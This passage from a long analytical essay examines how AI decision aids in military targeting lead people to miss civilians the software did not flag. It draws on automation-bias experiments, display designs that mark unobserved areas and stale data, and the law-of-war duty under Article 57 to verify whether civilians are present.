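If marks steer attention, people might do better by searching an image before they see the marks. US regulators require that order for this kind of software in breast screening. Kunar tested it with 20 students, who each judged 1,000 images in each condition. Overall, the students missed 21 percent of cancers when they searched first and 29 percent when the marks were there from the start. Searching first did not increase false alarms.

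The improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. Where the box was right, misses rose from 6 to 11 percent. Where there was no box, the order made no significant difference. A sample of 20 students, each viewing 20 such images per condition, may be too small to detect a modest benefit, but the result does not support the idea that an independent first look solves the problem of unmarked targets. The students spent only about half a second on the second look, so they were not searching the picture again.

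Results conflict on whether people search an image thoroughly when they look at it before seeing the software's marks. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people who knew the marks would come later examined less of the image than people who had no software. Kunar's participants still did better overall when they looked before seeing the marks.

When Kunar made the aid optional, participants consulted it on only 34 percent of images. They missed 32 percent of cancers, compared with 26 percent when the aid's boxes appeared automatically.

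A message that the software found nothing can also lead people to miss more. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested 152 people in four groups, replacing the boxes with a message beside the image. Two groups saw a message only when the software suspected a cancer. The other two saw one on every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", and missed more cancers. The equivalent in a targeting file would be the line "no civilians detected", which on this evidence could be worse than no line at all. The study did not test a message stating that nobody had looked.

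### A second pair of eyes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had not announced. The pairs missed 31 percent of these events, but would have missed only about 10 percent if the two people's misses had been unrelated.

In breast screening, a second reader does help. Many European countries have two people read each mammogram, and in an experiment that Kunar cites, pairs missed fewer cancers than single readers, whether they sat together or in separate rooms. This is compatible with Skitka's result, because the co-pilots in that study shared one screen and one aid with the pilot and had multiplication problems to work through, while the second reader of a mammogram has the same job as the first. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters, but they suggest that adding a person to a room where everyone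 watches the same marked-up feed will achieve little.

Software can also replace the second reader. Patterson and Kunar describe work by Ng and colleagues in which AI read the mammograms separately and any disagreement with the human reader went to another person. This did as well as two human readers, and in some cases better. In a strike cell, the equivalent would be a watcher who searches the video without seeing the software's boxes and whose report of a person counts even if the software found nobody. This arrangement would still miss anyone whom neither the watcher nor the software detected.

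### From the laboratory to a strike cell

Students, pilots and radiologists all overlooked more when an aid had not flagged something, so drone crews probably do too. It is unclear whether experience protects against this. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which experienced radiologists relied less on the software, but in another of Mosier's studies the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

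The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to strike cells. Kunar's students spent little more than a second on their first look at an image, while a strike cell may watch a building for hours. The Kabul cell, however, saw the courtyard for only two minutes. A cell also has several members, who know that lives depend on them. Other differences make the cell's task harder. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were never wrong, whereas a drone crew has a blurred picture. People reading mammograms look only for cancer, whereas a crew's main task is to follow a suspect.

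Armed forces could measure the effect directly. Researchers have put a known cancer case into a clinic's ordinary workload, and a training unit could do the same with recorded drone video. The video would show volunteers walking through a yard, one of whom the software had missed. Half the crews would see the software's boxes around the people it detected, and half would see no boxes. Experiments so far have not measured the difference in how many crews in each group notice the missed volunteer.

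## Design studies: displays that show gaps in coverage and the age of data

The warnings that researchers have tried did little for people the software had not flagged, because a general warning doesn't point to any particular place. Another approach is to mark gaps and old data on the display, such as a yard that nobody filmed or a report that is twelve days old, so that the reviewer can ask about them as they would about a flagged vehicle.

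Search teams, pilots and soldiers have used or tested most parts of a display that shows gaps in coverage and the age of data. Their experience is good evidence of whether people understand the markings and how the markings change decisions. It does not show that a reviewer who sees them would spare a civilian the sensors had missed, because none of the tests measured that.

### One screen, before and after

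Suppose the suspected rocket store has two floors of 1,000 square feet each, and a family used to live upstairs. Twelve days ago, an informant reported that they had left. A drone has filmed the street side for six hours over three afternoons. The table describes two invented nomination screens for this strike, one ordinary and one redrawn.

| Field | Ordinary screen | Redrawn screen |
|---|---|---|
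| Map | House outlined on a satellite image | Same image, with the street in clear colour and the back yard and every roof shaded "not observed" |
| Age of data | Date and clock time on each item | "Last video 41 hours old", in a faded symbol; "satellite image 63 days old" |
| Civilians | "None observed" | Street: "observed, nobody seen". Yard and ground floor: "not observed". Upper floor: "assumed empty" |
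| No-strike list | "No match" | "No match. Last review of this building: six years ago" |
| Casualties | "CDE 4 Low" | "CDE 4 Low if the family has left. 10 to 30 casualties if it has stayed" |
| How analysts established that civilians were absent | No such field | "One informant, 12 days ago. No check since" |

Both screens are based on the same intelligence, but only the second gives a reviewer something to question. The reviewer could order a night flight over the yard or ask someone to contact the informant again.

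The range comes from the American casualty formula, with the house counted as dual-use if the family is still there. The formula gives 10 casualties at an assumed density of 5 people per 1,000 square feet, and 30 at 15 per 1,000, the density assumed if displaced relatives have moved in. A cutoff of 20 falls inside this range, so the armed force would have to decide in advance which end to compare with it. If it uses the lower end, the range will not change who approves the strike.

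### Three marks for an empty place

The label "observed, nobody seen" is more careful than "observed empty", since there can still be about a 50 percent chance that civilians are present after one picture shows nobody. But an analyst might also assign 50 percent to a yard that nobody filmed, having no idea whether anyone is there, so the probability alone can't always distinguish a poor look from no look.

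*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article in the technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, deals with a related problem, identifying objects beyond the horizon from sparse evidence. The approach aims to show the operator uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance separately. The theory it builds on allows some belief to be assigned to "either" instead of dividing all of it between the two answers.

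Suppose each look at the yard from the drone has a 0.3 chance of revealing civilians who are there. If a look shows no one, 0.3 of the belief goes to "nobody there" and 0.7 stays with "either". If nobody has looked, all of it stays with "either". An informant whom analysts trust only slightly could produce the same 0.3 and 0.7, so the numbers don't distinguish an observation from an assumption, and the display needs a different mark for each.

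### Coverage maps in search and rescue

Morse, Engh and Goodrich (2010), in *UAV Video Coverage Quality Maps and Prioritized Indexing*, designed a map for volunteers who look for missing hikers with small drones. Wind throws such aircraft about, and field trials had shown that it was often hard to tell which ground the team had searched well. Their program works out where the camera pointed in each frame and scores every point on the ground:

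Score of one view = cos(angle) ÷ (1 + distance ÷ α)

The angle is zero when the camera looks straight down at flat ground, and α is a scaling distance. With α set at 50 metres, a drone 100 metres directly overhead gives a score of 0.33. If it banks and sees the same point at 60 degrees from the vertical, the distance is 200 metres and the score falls to 0.10. Points behind a ridge get zero, and the program can highlight them so that a ground team knows to go there. The scores of several views combine as

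Total = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

This treats the views as independent, which they rarely are. A person beside a rock may be visible from only one side, and the terrain model doesn't include the rock. Morse and colleagues therefore offer a second version that multiplies each view's score by how much its direction differs from that of the most similar other view. With this correction, adding views can lower the total even though the searchers know more. Two views from opposite sides, each with a score of 0.3, give a total of 0.51, but adding two more from the remaining sides lowers it to 0.48. The shading is suitable for comparing places, but a reviewer should not read it as the probability of having found someone.

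The map can also let old views expire, since a person may have walked into an area after the drone left. A separate layer records which of the camera's video the watchers have played back, so it would show what nobody has opened. It would not have revealed the child in the Kabul courtyard, because the strike cell had the video on screen and was watching the car.

To test the scoring, the researchers showed 18 volunteers 82 frames of real search video for two seconds each. They had drawn a figure in a red shirt and blue jeans into 52 of the frames. The correlation between score and detection was 0.56, so the score accounted for a little under a third of the variation in detection. Volunteers said the background behind the figure often mattered more. The researchers call this a partial validation. They did not test whether the map helps searchers find more people or find them sooner.

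Such maps would suit the way rescuers already work. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026), professionals from five agencies described repeatedly updating their plans as teams reported places where they had found nobody. They had limited digital support. Some used mapping software that draws each searcher's path, but a path doesn't show how much the searcher could see from it.

### Data age in the cockpit

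Pilots in the United States can receive weather radar pictures in flight from NEXRAD, a national network of ground stations. Each picture is a mosaic of scans that different stations made at different times, and the display gives the age of the mosaic in minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, warned in a safety alert that the weather shown could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicated (NTSB, 2012).

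Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* describes an accident in which the cockpit indicator would have given the radar picture's age as one minute, while the picture was up to 8 minutes and 22 seconds behind the real weather. Although training material has explained the delay for years, a writer for Aviation Week found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentions cockpit radar. Eight involved loss of control in flight, and several pilots had misread the pictures. The count leaves out pilots who avoided storms thanks to the same display, so it cannot show that the display does more harm than good.

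The way a display states the age of data also affects how quickly and accurately people read it. When 21 participants compared radar pictures with three kinds of time stamp, they were fastest and most accurate with a plain statement of age. When the delay was long, they were slow and inaccurate with coordinated universal time, the format that many weather products use. Military staff also often work in universal time, so a tired reviewer who sees a stamp such as "0340Z" has to calculate the age of the data.

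A targeting file also combines data of different ages. An analyst may have saved it this morning with video from two days ago and a building category from a decade ago. A single date at the top would hide the age of the older data, as it did in the cockpit display. At Minab, the useful figure would have been the time since anyone last confirmed the building's use.

Information about people also goes out of date faster than information about buildings. If one house in ten changes occupants each day, a twelve-day-old report is still right for about 28 percent of houses (0.9¹²). A symbol for occupancy should therefore fade within days, while one for the building could last for months. Nobody has good figures for how often houses change occupants in a besieged town, so the designer would have to choose how fast the symbol fades.

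### Faded icons and threat bars

Most studies find that showing uncertainty on maps changes how people perform, according to a 2015 review summarised in the textbook chapter *Uncertainty and Decision-Making*. In experiments on air defence and target recognition, the change was sometimes an improvement and sometimes not.

People can read uncertainty from symbols. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, blurred or blended the icons for radar contacts that might be friendly or hostile, and participants could sort and rank the icons by uncertainty. Showing uncertainty on the display has also helped people locate submarines in simulations. In a related set of experiments, *Displaying uncertainty* found few differences between display formats, but participants did better when the uncertainty information was more specific. Designers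 can therefore worry less about whether to fade or blur a symbol than about whether the system can provide precise information about uncertainty.

*Comparing uncertainty visualizations* (2011) used a simulated task in which people defended a city against objects that might be missiles. Participants performed best when they could switch between displays, and adding numbers to the icons had little effect. When any form of probability was available, they fired while the objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing earlier may be sensible in missile defence, but in a strike on a house it would mean attacking on weaker evidence.

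A US Army experiment found a similar loss of caution. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) put 36 soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. The soldiers judged from camouflage whether a figure walking towards them down a street was friend or enemy. Sometimes the software drew only a box around the figure. At other times it added a threat estimate, shown as a bar or a row of ten dots, which changed as the figure approached.

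There was little evidence that either estimate reduced errors overall, but the soldiers' behaviour did change for distant figures in clear, unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, about 18 percent of their "enemy" calls and 38 percent of their "friend" calls were wrong, so they were careful about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, the error rates were 33 and 37 percent, so that extra care had gone. With the bar, both rates were 39 percent, although the interval printed for one of these estimates does not contain the estimate itself. The study had so few soldiers that the sizes of these changes are uncertain. But a drone feed also shows small, distant figures, and these were the ones for which the soldiers relied on the software.

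The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian, a task meant to keep them busy. The paper does not report how many of those civilians they noticed. It also omits response times, because a programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second. The experiment therefore does not show whether the displays slowed the soldiers down or drew their eyes away from the windows.

The placement of information on a display can determine whether anyone reads it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) tested two ways of showing confidence scores from target-recognition software on a digital map that military users carry. Users understood the situation better with labels that were always visible than with dots that showed the score only when the cursor rested on them. The test had few users and compared only these two designs. Permanent labels also take up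 space, and a map of a crowded street could need hundreds of them.

### Software that searches for signs of civilians

These displays show what information the system lacks. Other tools are meant to fill the gaps using records that planners seldom have time to read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two such tools, which engineers from Palantir, the maker of Maven, demonstrated in Washington in June 2025.

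The Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians might be. It always searches the no-strike list, and the customer can add other data, such as phone locations. The software requires the operator to run the check, but the customer decides the radius, the data to search and how many times to repeat the check during planning.

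The other tool, Target Workbench, has an optional AI component that scans news reports, aid agencies' documents, videos, photographs and social media posts for signs that civilians are present. The user confirms or rejects each proposed sign before it goes into the check. Esteban Burgos-Herrera, one of the engineers, said the component could track transient civilians whom users might otherwise find hard to account for, and stressed that people make the decisions.

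These are the vendor's claims. The magazine cites no independent test, and Palantir's engineers gave no figure for how many civilian sites the software misses or wrongly reports. Still, a program that read the migration reports on Hawija, or the business listings that included the Minab school, might have given planners a reason to stop. It would have had less information about the Malaka house in Gaza, because there is no known public record of the relatives who had moved in.

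An outside evaluator could test the software on old cases. Using only records that existed before the Hawija strike, they would run the check on the warehouses and count how many buildings it flagged among those where people are now known to have lived. They would also need to run it on empty districts, because users would soon stop paying attention to a tool that flags every district.

How the tool reports a search that finds nothing matters as much as its hit rate. "No civilian sites found" could mean that analysts searched many current sources or only one old list. The mammogram experiments suggest that such a message can itself lead people to miss more. A safer message would list the sources, their dates and the area searched, and keep the buildings marked "not observed".

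Military interest in such software in 2025 was partly about speed. That June, an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that made recommendations to teams attacking moving or newly found targets. The Air Force said it aimed to reduce mental workload and speed up parts of the process. Lauren Spink of CIVIC told the magazine that she saw a tension between the speed AI could offer and the need to assess thoroughly who is in the area. The time saved could allow a second look at the yard, but only if commanders don't use it for more targets.

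According to the magazine, no outside rule fixes the settings of the check. A commander who sets a short radius and searches only the no-strike list meets the software's requirements as fully as one who searches twenty sources. A military requirement could set a minimum radius and a minimum number of sources, and could require the file to record the commander's choices. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would have been an obvious body to write that requirement. The administration had sought to close the centre, although a defence official told the magazine that closing it would require Congress to change the law.

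### Objections and replies

A display can show only known gaps. At Hawija, a coverage map would have shaded the workshop roofs, but it would not have shown that families from other provinces were stuck in the town. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* lists this among the basic difficulties of combining information, since the true answer may not be among the options considered. The paper's method allows for that possibility in the calculation, much as the search team for Flight 447 allowed for a search that had failed for unknown reasons. A targeting display could similarly treat every building interior as "not observed" until somebody supplies evidence about it.

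That rule would shade almost every roof in a city, and reviewers might stop noticing the shading. The designer could limit the marks to buildings inside the hazard area and make them largest where an assumption decides the result, such as on the upper floor of the rocket store.

A map that shows no gaps could also reassure people wrongly, as happened to pilots who trusted a one-minute age indicator. On one of Morse and colleagues' flights, a map that counted only how often the camera had seen each point made the whole area look thoroughly searched, although the drone had seen part of it only from far away or at a poor angle. They shaded the map by quality of view instead. That helps if the quality score is right, but a score based on distance and angle would rate a street as highly at dusk as at noon.

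Even an accurate "unknown" may not make people more careful. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should bomb a farmhouse to kill a maker of chemical weapons when a second person was inside. When that person was an innocent farmer, 24 percent said yes, compared with 58.5 percent when nothing was known about the person and 78 percent when it was another enemy soldier. Results from 2020 were similar. The participants were members of the public recruited online, without the training and legal advice that officers have. They also knew that somebody was in the farmhouse. A mark that reads "not observed" doesn't show whether anyone is there, so it might restrain people less. Designers could address this by showing the range on the redrawn screen, since "10 to 30 casualties if the family has stayed" describes particular people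 who may be there, but the study did not test that wording.

Commanders under time pressure may skip the display. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators running a simulated search with several drones felt pressed to answer the many alerts and often missed important messages from the software advising them. Commanders may also have bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. A required entry is harder to bypass than a warning, but an analyst with many files to finish can paste the same sentence into all of them. Supervisors could check for this by comparing entries across files.

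David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who welcomes the Palantir tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they would not apply in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, with commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. The strike on the Minab school, on the first day of a war against a state, is evidence against his expectation that commanders would be far from civilians.

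His point about numbers is harder to answer. Nobody can carefully document the absence of civilians for ten thousand targets a day, but software could fill in the age of the data and the unobserved areas from the drone's records, leaving the analyst one line to write. For the Kabul courtyard, that line might have read, "Yard observed for two minutes. House never observed."

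## Legal analysis: the duty to find out whether civilians are present

A reviewer who reads a line such as "House never observed" learns that nobody looked. Whether somebody then has to look depends on the law of war, mainly Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) analyses the article clause by clause. Quéguiner was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) but wrote in a personal capacity. The table applies each clause to the suspected rocket store.

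| Clause | What attackers must do | At the rocket store |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Applies before anyone has chosen the house as a target |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and that the protocol does not prohibit attacking it | Confirm that the house holds rockets |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians | Choose the bomb, the aim point and the hour |
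| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage | Weigh the danger to the neighbours against the value of destroying the rockets |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Stop and reassess if a family walks into the yard |
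| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Phone the residents, unless the group would use the time to move the rockets |
| 57(3) | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Hit the rockets on an empty road, if that works as well |

Article 57(2)(a) addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, but the duty to cancel also applies to the crew carrying it out. Quéguiner describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who noticed a church beside his target after releasing a guided bomb and steered the bomb into the woods. He also imagines a tank driver who has orders to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering under it. The driver may not assume that the planners allowed for them. He must at least pause so that they can leave, or ask for confirmation of the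 order.

### Treaty and custom

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The treaty rule also applies only to international armed conflicts, so it did not cover the Dutch air war against Islamic State. The strikes in Kabul, Hawija, Gaza and Minab therefore all came under customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

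Customary law covers much of the same ground. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the verification clause likely to be customary law in civil as well as international wars. It is less settled how closely the customary rule follows the treaty's wording. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israeli armed forces, in a personal capacity, accepted that custom requires some precautions but said there were disagreements about the rule's exact scope and phrasing. Those disagreements matter here because the case for a duty to look for bystanders depends on the wording.

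### A duty to look for bystanders

The verification clause concerns "the objectives to be attacked". The neighbours of the rocket store are not objectives, so an attacker who has confirmed that the rockets are there could argue that he has verified everything the clause requires.

Quéguiner argues that attackers must also gather information about the target's immediate surroundings as part of verification, because nobody can weigh the expected harm without knowing who is nearby. The end of the clause gives this reading some support. It requires attackers to verify that the protocol does not prohibit the attack, and the protocol prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

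The clause on weapons and methods is a firmer basis for this duty, because a planner cannot choose the least harmful hour without some idea of where people are. It also applies when the expected harm is far from excessive. Suppose the rockets were important enough to justify risking five lives, and one more check would show that the family leaves for the market at nine. Proportionality alone would allow an attack at eight, but the duty to minimise harm would require the check and the later attack, if both were feasible.

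Constant care has the broadest scope but the vaguest wording. Quéguiner argues that it can create duties of its own, contrary to the common view that it is only a preamble, because it covers military operations in general, including troop movements before any fighting. It might therefore apply to how a headquarters assigns its drones during a campaign. It is more doubtful that it applies to the peacetime upkeep of a target database, which went wrong at Minab, because the ICRC commentary that Quéguiner cites defines military operations as activities carried out "with a view to combat".

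Rules about doubt protect undetected people less than one might expect. Under the protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and since 2023 the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But these presumptions help only someone an attacker has noticed and is considering attacking. No rule requires an attacker to presume that an unseen room has people in it. Diakonia's guide applies the duty of precaution "whenever civilians are present", a condition that is not in Article 57 and that an attacker may not know is met.

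The case that an attacker has some duty to look for civilians is strong, since three clauses would make little sense without it. How hard the attacker must look is much less clear.

### What the commander knew and what he should have sought

International judges have rarely examined the duty to find out whether civilians are present. The leading test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, using the available information sensibly, could have foreseen excessive casualties.

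The test supports both sides of the dispute. If the hypothetical commander must be reasonably well informed, a real one cannot excuse himself by not asking. But the judges also limited him to the available information, and "available" can mean what was already in the file or what he could have learned with a phone call. The migration reports on displaced people in Hawija were public, yet apparently none of them reached the planners. The estimate of no casualties at night might have been reasonable on the narrower meaning, but it was not on the wider one. Galić was on trial for a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians, so the judges did not need to decide which meaning they intended.

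Several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared when they ratified the protocol that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable military commander standard as a reasonable, good-faith assessment of what the commander knew at the time. "Known" is narrower than "reasonably available", although lawyers often use the two terms interchangeably.

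NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and critics claimed that its aircraft flew too high to tell civilians from soldiers. According to a 2000 report to the tribunal's prosecutor, quoted by Wolf, a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify them. This duty begins long before the decision to attack, but it was written about targets and applies to neighbouring houses only by extension.

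The committee that reported to the ICTY prosecutor also suggested, in its passages on environmental damage, that a commander would need "actual or constructive knowledge" of grave effects. Constructive knowledge is what a person ought to have known. The committee warned that this would be hard to prove, and the prosecutor opened no investigation into the bombing.

These positions can be reconciled by judging the decision on the information the attacker had and asking separately whether the attacker did enough to gather information. Without the second question, commanders who did less to check for civilians would be held less accountable.

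Criminal liability requires more than a breach of this duty. The Galić judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, accepting the possibility of the result, but excludes mere negligence. For disproportionate attacks, the statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive. A planner who carelessly failed to ask who slept in a workshop would probably have committed no crime. The state could still be responsible, since the precautions are, according to Quéguiner, binding obligations rather than advice on good practice.

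### What "feasible" covers

Feasible precautions are usually defined as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. This definition comes from a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, which Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites.

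The attacker's available sensors are the easiest of these circumstances to assess. Quéguiner writes that no state has to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. An air force with six drones over a city therefore has to do more to check for civilians than an air force with no drones. Some lawyers object that this holds richer armies to a stricter law. Quéguiner replies that the word "feasible" already makes the standard relative, and that the rules exist to protect civilians, whoever attacks them.

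Attackers may also consider time and danger. The ICTY committee accepted that a commander choosing between weapons may take into account his stocks, likely future needs, the timeliness of the attack and the risk to his own forces. The US manual likewise allows a commander to judge a precaution infeasible because it would endanger his troops or the mission. It is less clear how secrecy should count. It was a real military concern in the 2002 attack on Salah Shehadeh, but the Israeli commission still criticised the gaps in the intelligence.

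Under Wolf's version of the definition, a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a check would halve the number of civilians whom software wrongly lists as fighters. If the software is wrong about 20 of every 100 people it lists, the check spares ten civilians. If it is wrong about one in 100, the check spares one civilian for every 200 people listed. The delay caused by the check may be justified in the first case but not in the second.

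The weighing goes wrong if the attacker has never measured the error. Wolf therefore thinks the first precaution is to find out how often listings are wrong. His argument applies equally to people the sensors miss, though he does not extend it to them. A commander who assumes his cameras miss almost nobody will see little benefit in another look and conclude in good faith that it isn't required.

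### Must the attacker wait for another drone pass?

No clause specifies how many passes an attacker must make, so the number depends on the target. Here, the rockets are in a house, the drone is nearby and nobody has filmed the yard at night. Using the earlier invented figures, there is a 51 percent chance that civilians are present after one picture shows nobody. A second look that is equally good and independent of the first would have about a 15 percent chance of revealing them (0.51 × 0.3). If that look would delay the attack by a few hours, and there is no sign that the group is about to use the rockets, the attacker would find it difficult to call a second look impracticable.

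Quéguiner says that attackers who doubt whether a target is military must obtain more information. Citing the scholar Jorge Urbina, he adds that if time passes between planning and attack, somebody must check that the target's nature has not changed. The reason for that rule applies even more to the people near the target, because they move far more often than buildings change use.

Quéguiner accepts a faster procedure for targets that appear suddenly, with criteria fixed in advance, as long as it leaves room for practical precautions. He cites a Human Rights Watch study of the 2003 Iraq war, which found that damage estimates usually worked rather well for planned targets but not for sudden ones.

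NATO's attack on a convoy near Djakovica on 14 April 1999 shows that a pause can be feasible during an operation. After several strikes, planners began to doubt that Yugoslav forces would travel in such a large convoy. They halted the attack for more than 20 minutes, sent in a slower aircraft and called off the operation when its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones. By then 70 to 75 civilians were dead. Quéguiner approves of the pause but says the planners could still be liable for not having these doubts before the first strikes.

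If another drone pass would be pointless because everyone is under a roof, the drone is the wrong tool, and the attacker has reason to call an informant or ask troops on the ground. The drone's limits do not prove that no precaution is left.

### May an evacuation order support an assumption of absence?

An evacuation order is evidence that some people have left. If four houses in five are empty after a warning, a planner may reasonably lower the estimate of how many civilians remain in the district. But the chance that ten houses are all empty would be only 11 percent (0.8¹⁰), assuming that households decide independently.

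The legal effect of a warning is narrower than its practical effect, because an attacker who gives one must still take the other precautions listed in Article 57. Warnings have long been meant to let civilians leave. Under the Lieber Code, which the US government issued during the Civil War, commanders were to announce a bombardment so that non-combatants could get out. Those who stay because they are ill, afraid of the road or have nowhere to go are still civilians under the law.

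The Galić judges held that a party must, as far as feasible, remove civilians from the vicinity of its own military targets, but that its failure to do so does not release the attacker from distinction and proportionality. The same reasoning should apply if residents disregard an attacker's order to leave, since they have even less duty to obey the attacker than to obey their own side.

An evacuation order can be a reason to look more closely, because people who stay behind may crowd together, as the Malaka family did in Gaza. A planner who knows this and still enters zero civilians for the whole zone is not making reasonable use of the available information. An officer who has watched a family load a car and drive away has much better grounds for concluding that they have left.

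### May a statistical figure stand in for observation?

The law does not prescribe a method for counting civilians. Quéguiner notes that planners nearly always depend on indirect information, and density tables and phone counts are both indirect. Forbidding such figures would be a mistake, because a planner who counts only visible people will record zero for every closed building, while one who uses the American density tables will at least assign people to a block of flats.

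A legal problem arises when an attacker uses a neighbourhood average to lower the estimate of civilians in a house that somebody could have checked. Under Quéguiner's standard, the attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available, so the average cannot replace an hour of phone tracing merely because it is quicker. Wolf's analysis of proxies supports this, although his subject is software that identifies fighters. He calls a feature such as frequent changes of phone a proxy, because it correlates with being a fighter without making anyone a fighter. An attacker who relies on a proxy must know that the correlation is strong enough. The share of phones still active in a district is a proxy for whether a family is at home, and the Israeli military has published nothing on how well it worked for individual houses in Gaza.

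A statistical figure is therefore most defensible as a minimum. It can raise the estimate for a building where the camera shows nobody, and direct evidence about the building can lower that estimate. American analysts are supposed to do something close to this when they have better information about a building than the table provides.

Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which people adjust too little from the first figure they receive. A machine's early casualty estimate may therefore still shape the commander's decision after new information has contradicted it. She similarly objects that the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV) encourages officers to treat a question of judgement as arithmetic. Neither concern makes an estimate unlawful, and an attacker without one could just as easily anchor on a sensor picture that shows no civilians.

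### What lawyers have written about decision-support software

Most of this writing is about people whom software wrongly marks as targets. Wolf divides the process into stages, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular man, and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. Carefully establishing that a factory is military would do little good if pilots then flew so high that they bombed a similar building. At each stage he looks for ways to reduce false positives, and by "false negatives" he means fighters who escape the list. In his terms, a stricter threshold protects civilians but lets more fighters escape.

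The trade-off is different for bystanders. A lower threshold for detecting people protects them, and the military disadvantage is that an attack may be delayed or abandoned because a warm water tank was mistaken for a person. Wolf treats incidental harm as a matter for the clause on weapons and methods, but he remarks that tracking a man until he reaches home, as the Israeli system known as "Where's Daddy?" reportedly did, would appear to maximise collateral damage.

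Human Rights Watch comes closer to the problem of missed people in its 2026 briefing for talks at the United Nations, which lists an output that "understates the expected civilian harm" among the errors that officers may accept from a machine. It argues that an officer who cannot see how unreliable the output is applies the law to a picture of the situation that he cannot test. It also argues that attackers cannot lawfully use a system that has not been tested enough for them to foresee how it will perform. For a person detector, that testing should cover its recall at the relevant height and time of day, though the briefing does not go into such detail. The briefing asks states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place.

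Work on bias could be extended in the same way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has published studies of bias in military AI. Wolf gives the example of a program trained on fighters from one ethnic group that then marks civilians from that group as fighters. A detector that misses children more often than adults is also biased, but the people it misses are absent from the list instead of wrongly on it.

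The most contested claim in the Human Rights Watch briefing is that an armed force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that leaves little time for checks. However, the definition of "feasible" refers to all the circumstances at the time and does not exclude those the attacker created. Commanders often have good reasons to act fast, such as surprise or the safety of their troops, and the ICTY committee accepted timeliness as a legitimate factor. But a high number of targets per day is not in itself such a reason. The argument may not be needed for Minab, because the school had stood there for more than a decade and somebody could have checked the entry long before the war began.

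Dorsey and Bo want the debate to move beyond autonomous weapons, because having a human decide has made decision-support systems seem harmless. According to Wolf's summary, Israel argues that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without the software. That is a fair point about errors the officers can catch, but it is weaker if their own count of the people in the house also comes from a calculation.

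### "Perfect knowledge was never required"

Military lawyers answer much of this by saying that the law has always allowed for ignorance. Article 57 is about what is feasible and what an attacker may expect. Quéguiner agrees that verification is not an obligation of result, and quotes the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein's view that "no absolute certainty can be guaranteed" and that the duty is one of due diligence and good faith. The ICTY committee cited the case of the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark. A Nuremberg tribunal acquitted him of wanton devastation although he may have been wrong about the military need for it.

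The reply is correct but incomplete. The deaths of ten people whom nobody detected do not prove that anyone broke the law, and Lieutenant General Said found no violation in Kabul. A rule that forbade attacks wherever an unseen person might be present would forbid almost every attack on a building, and no state has accepted such a rule.

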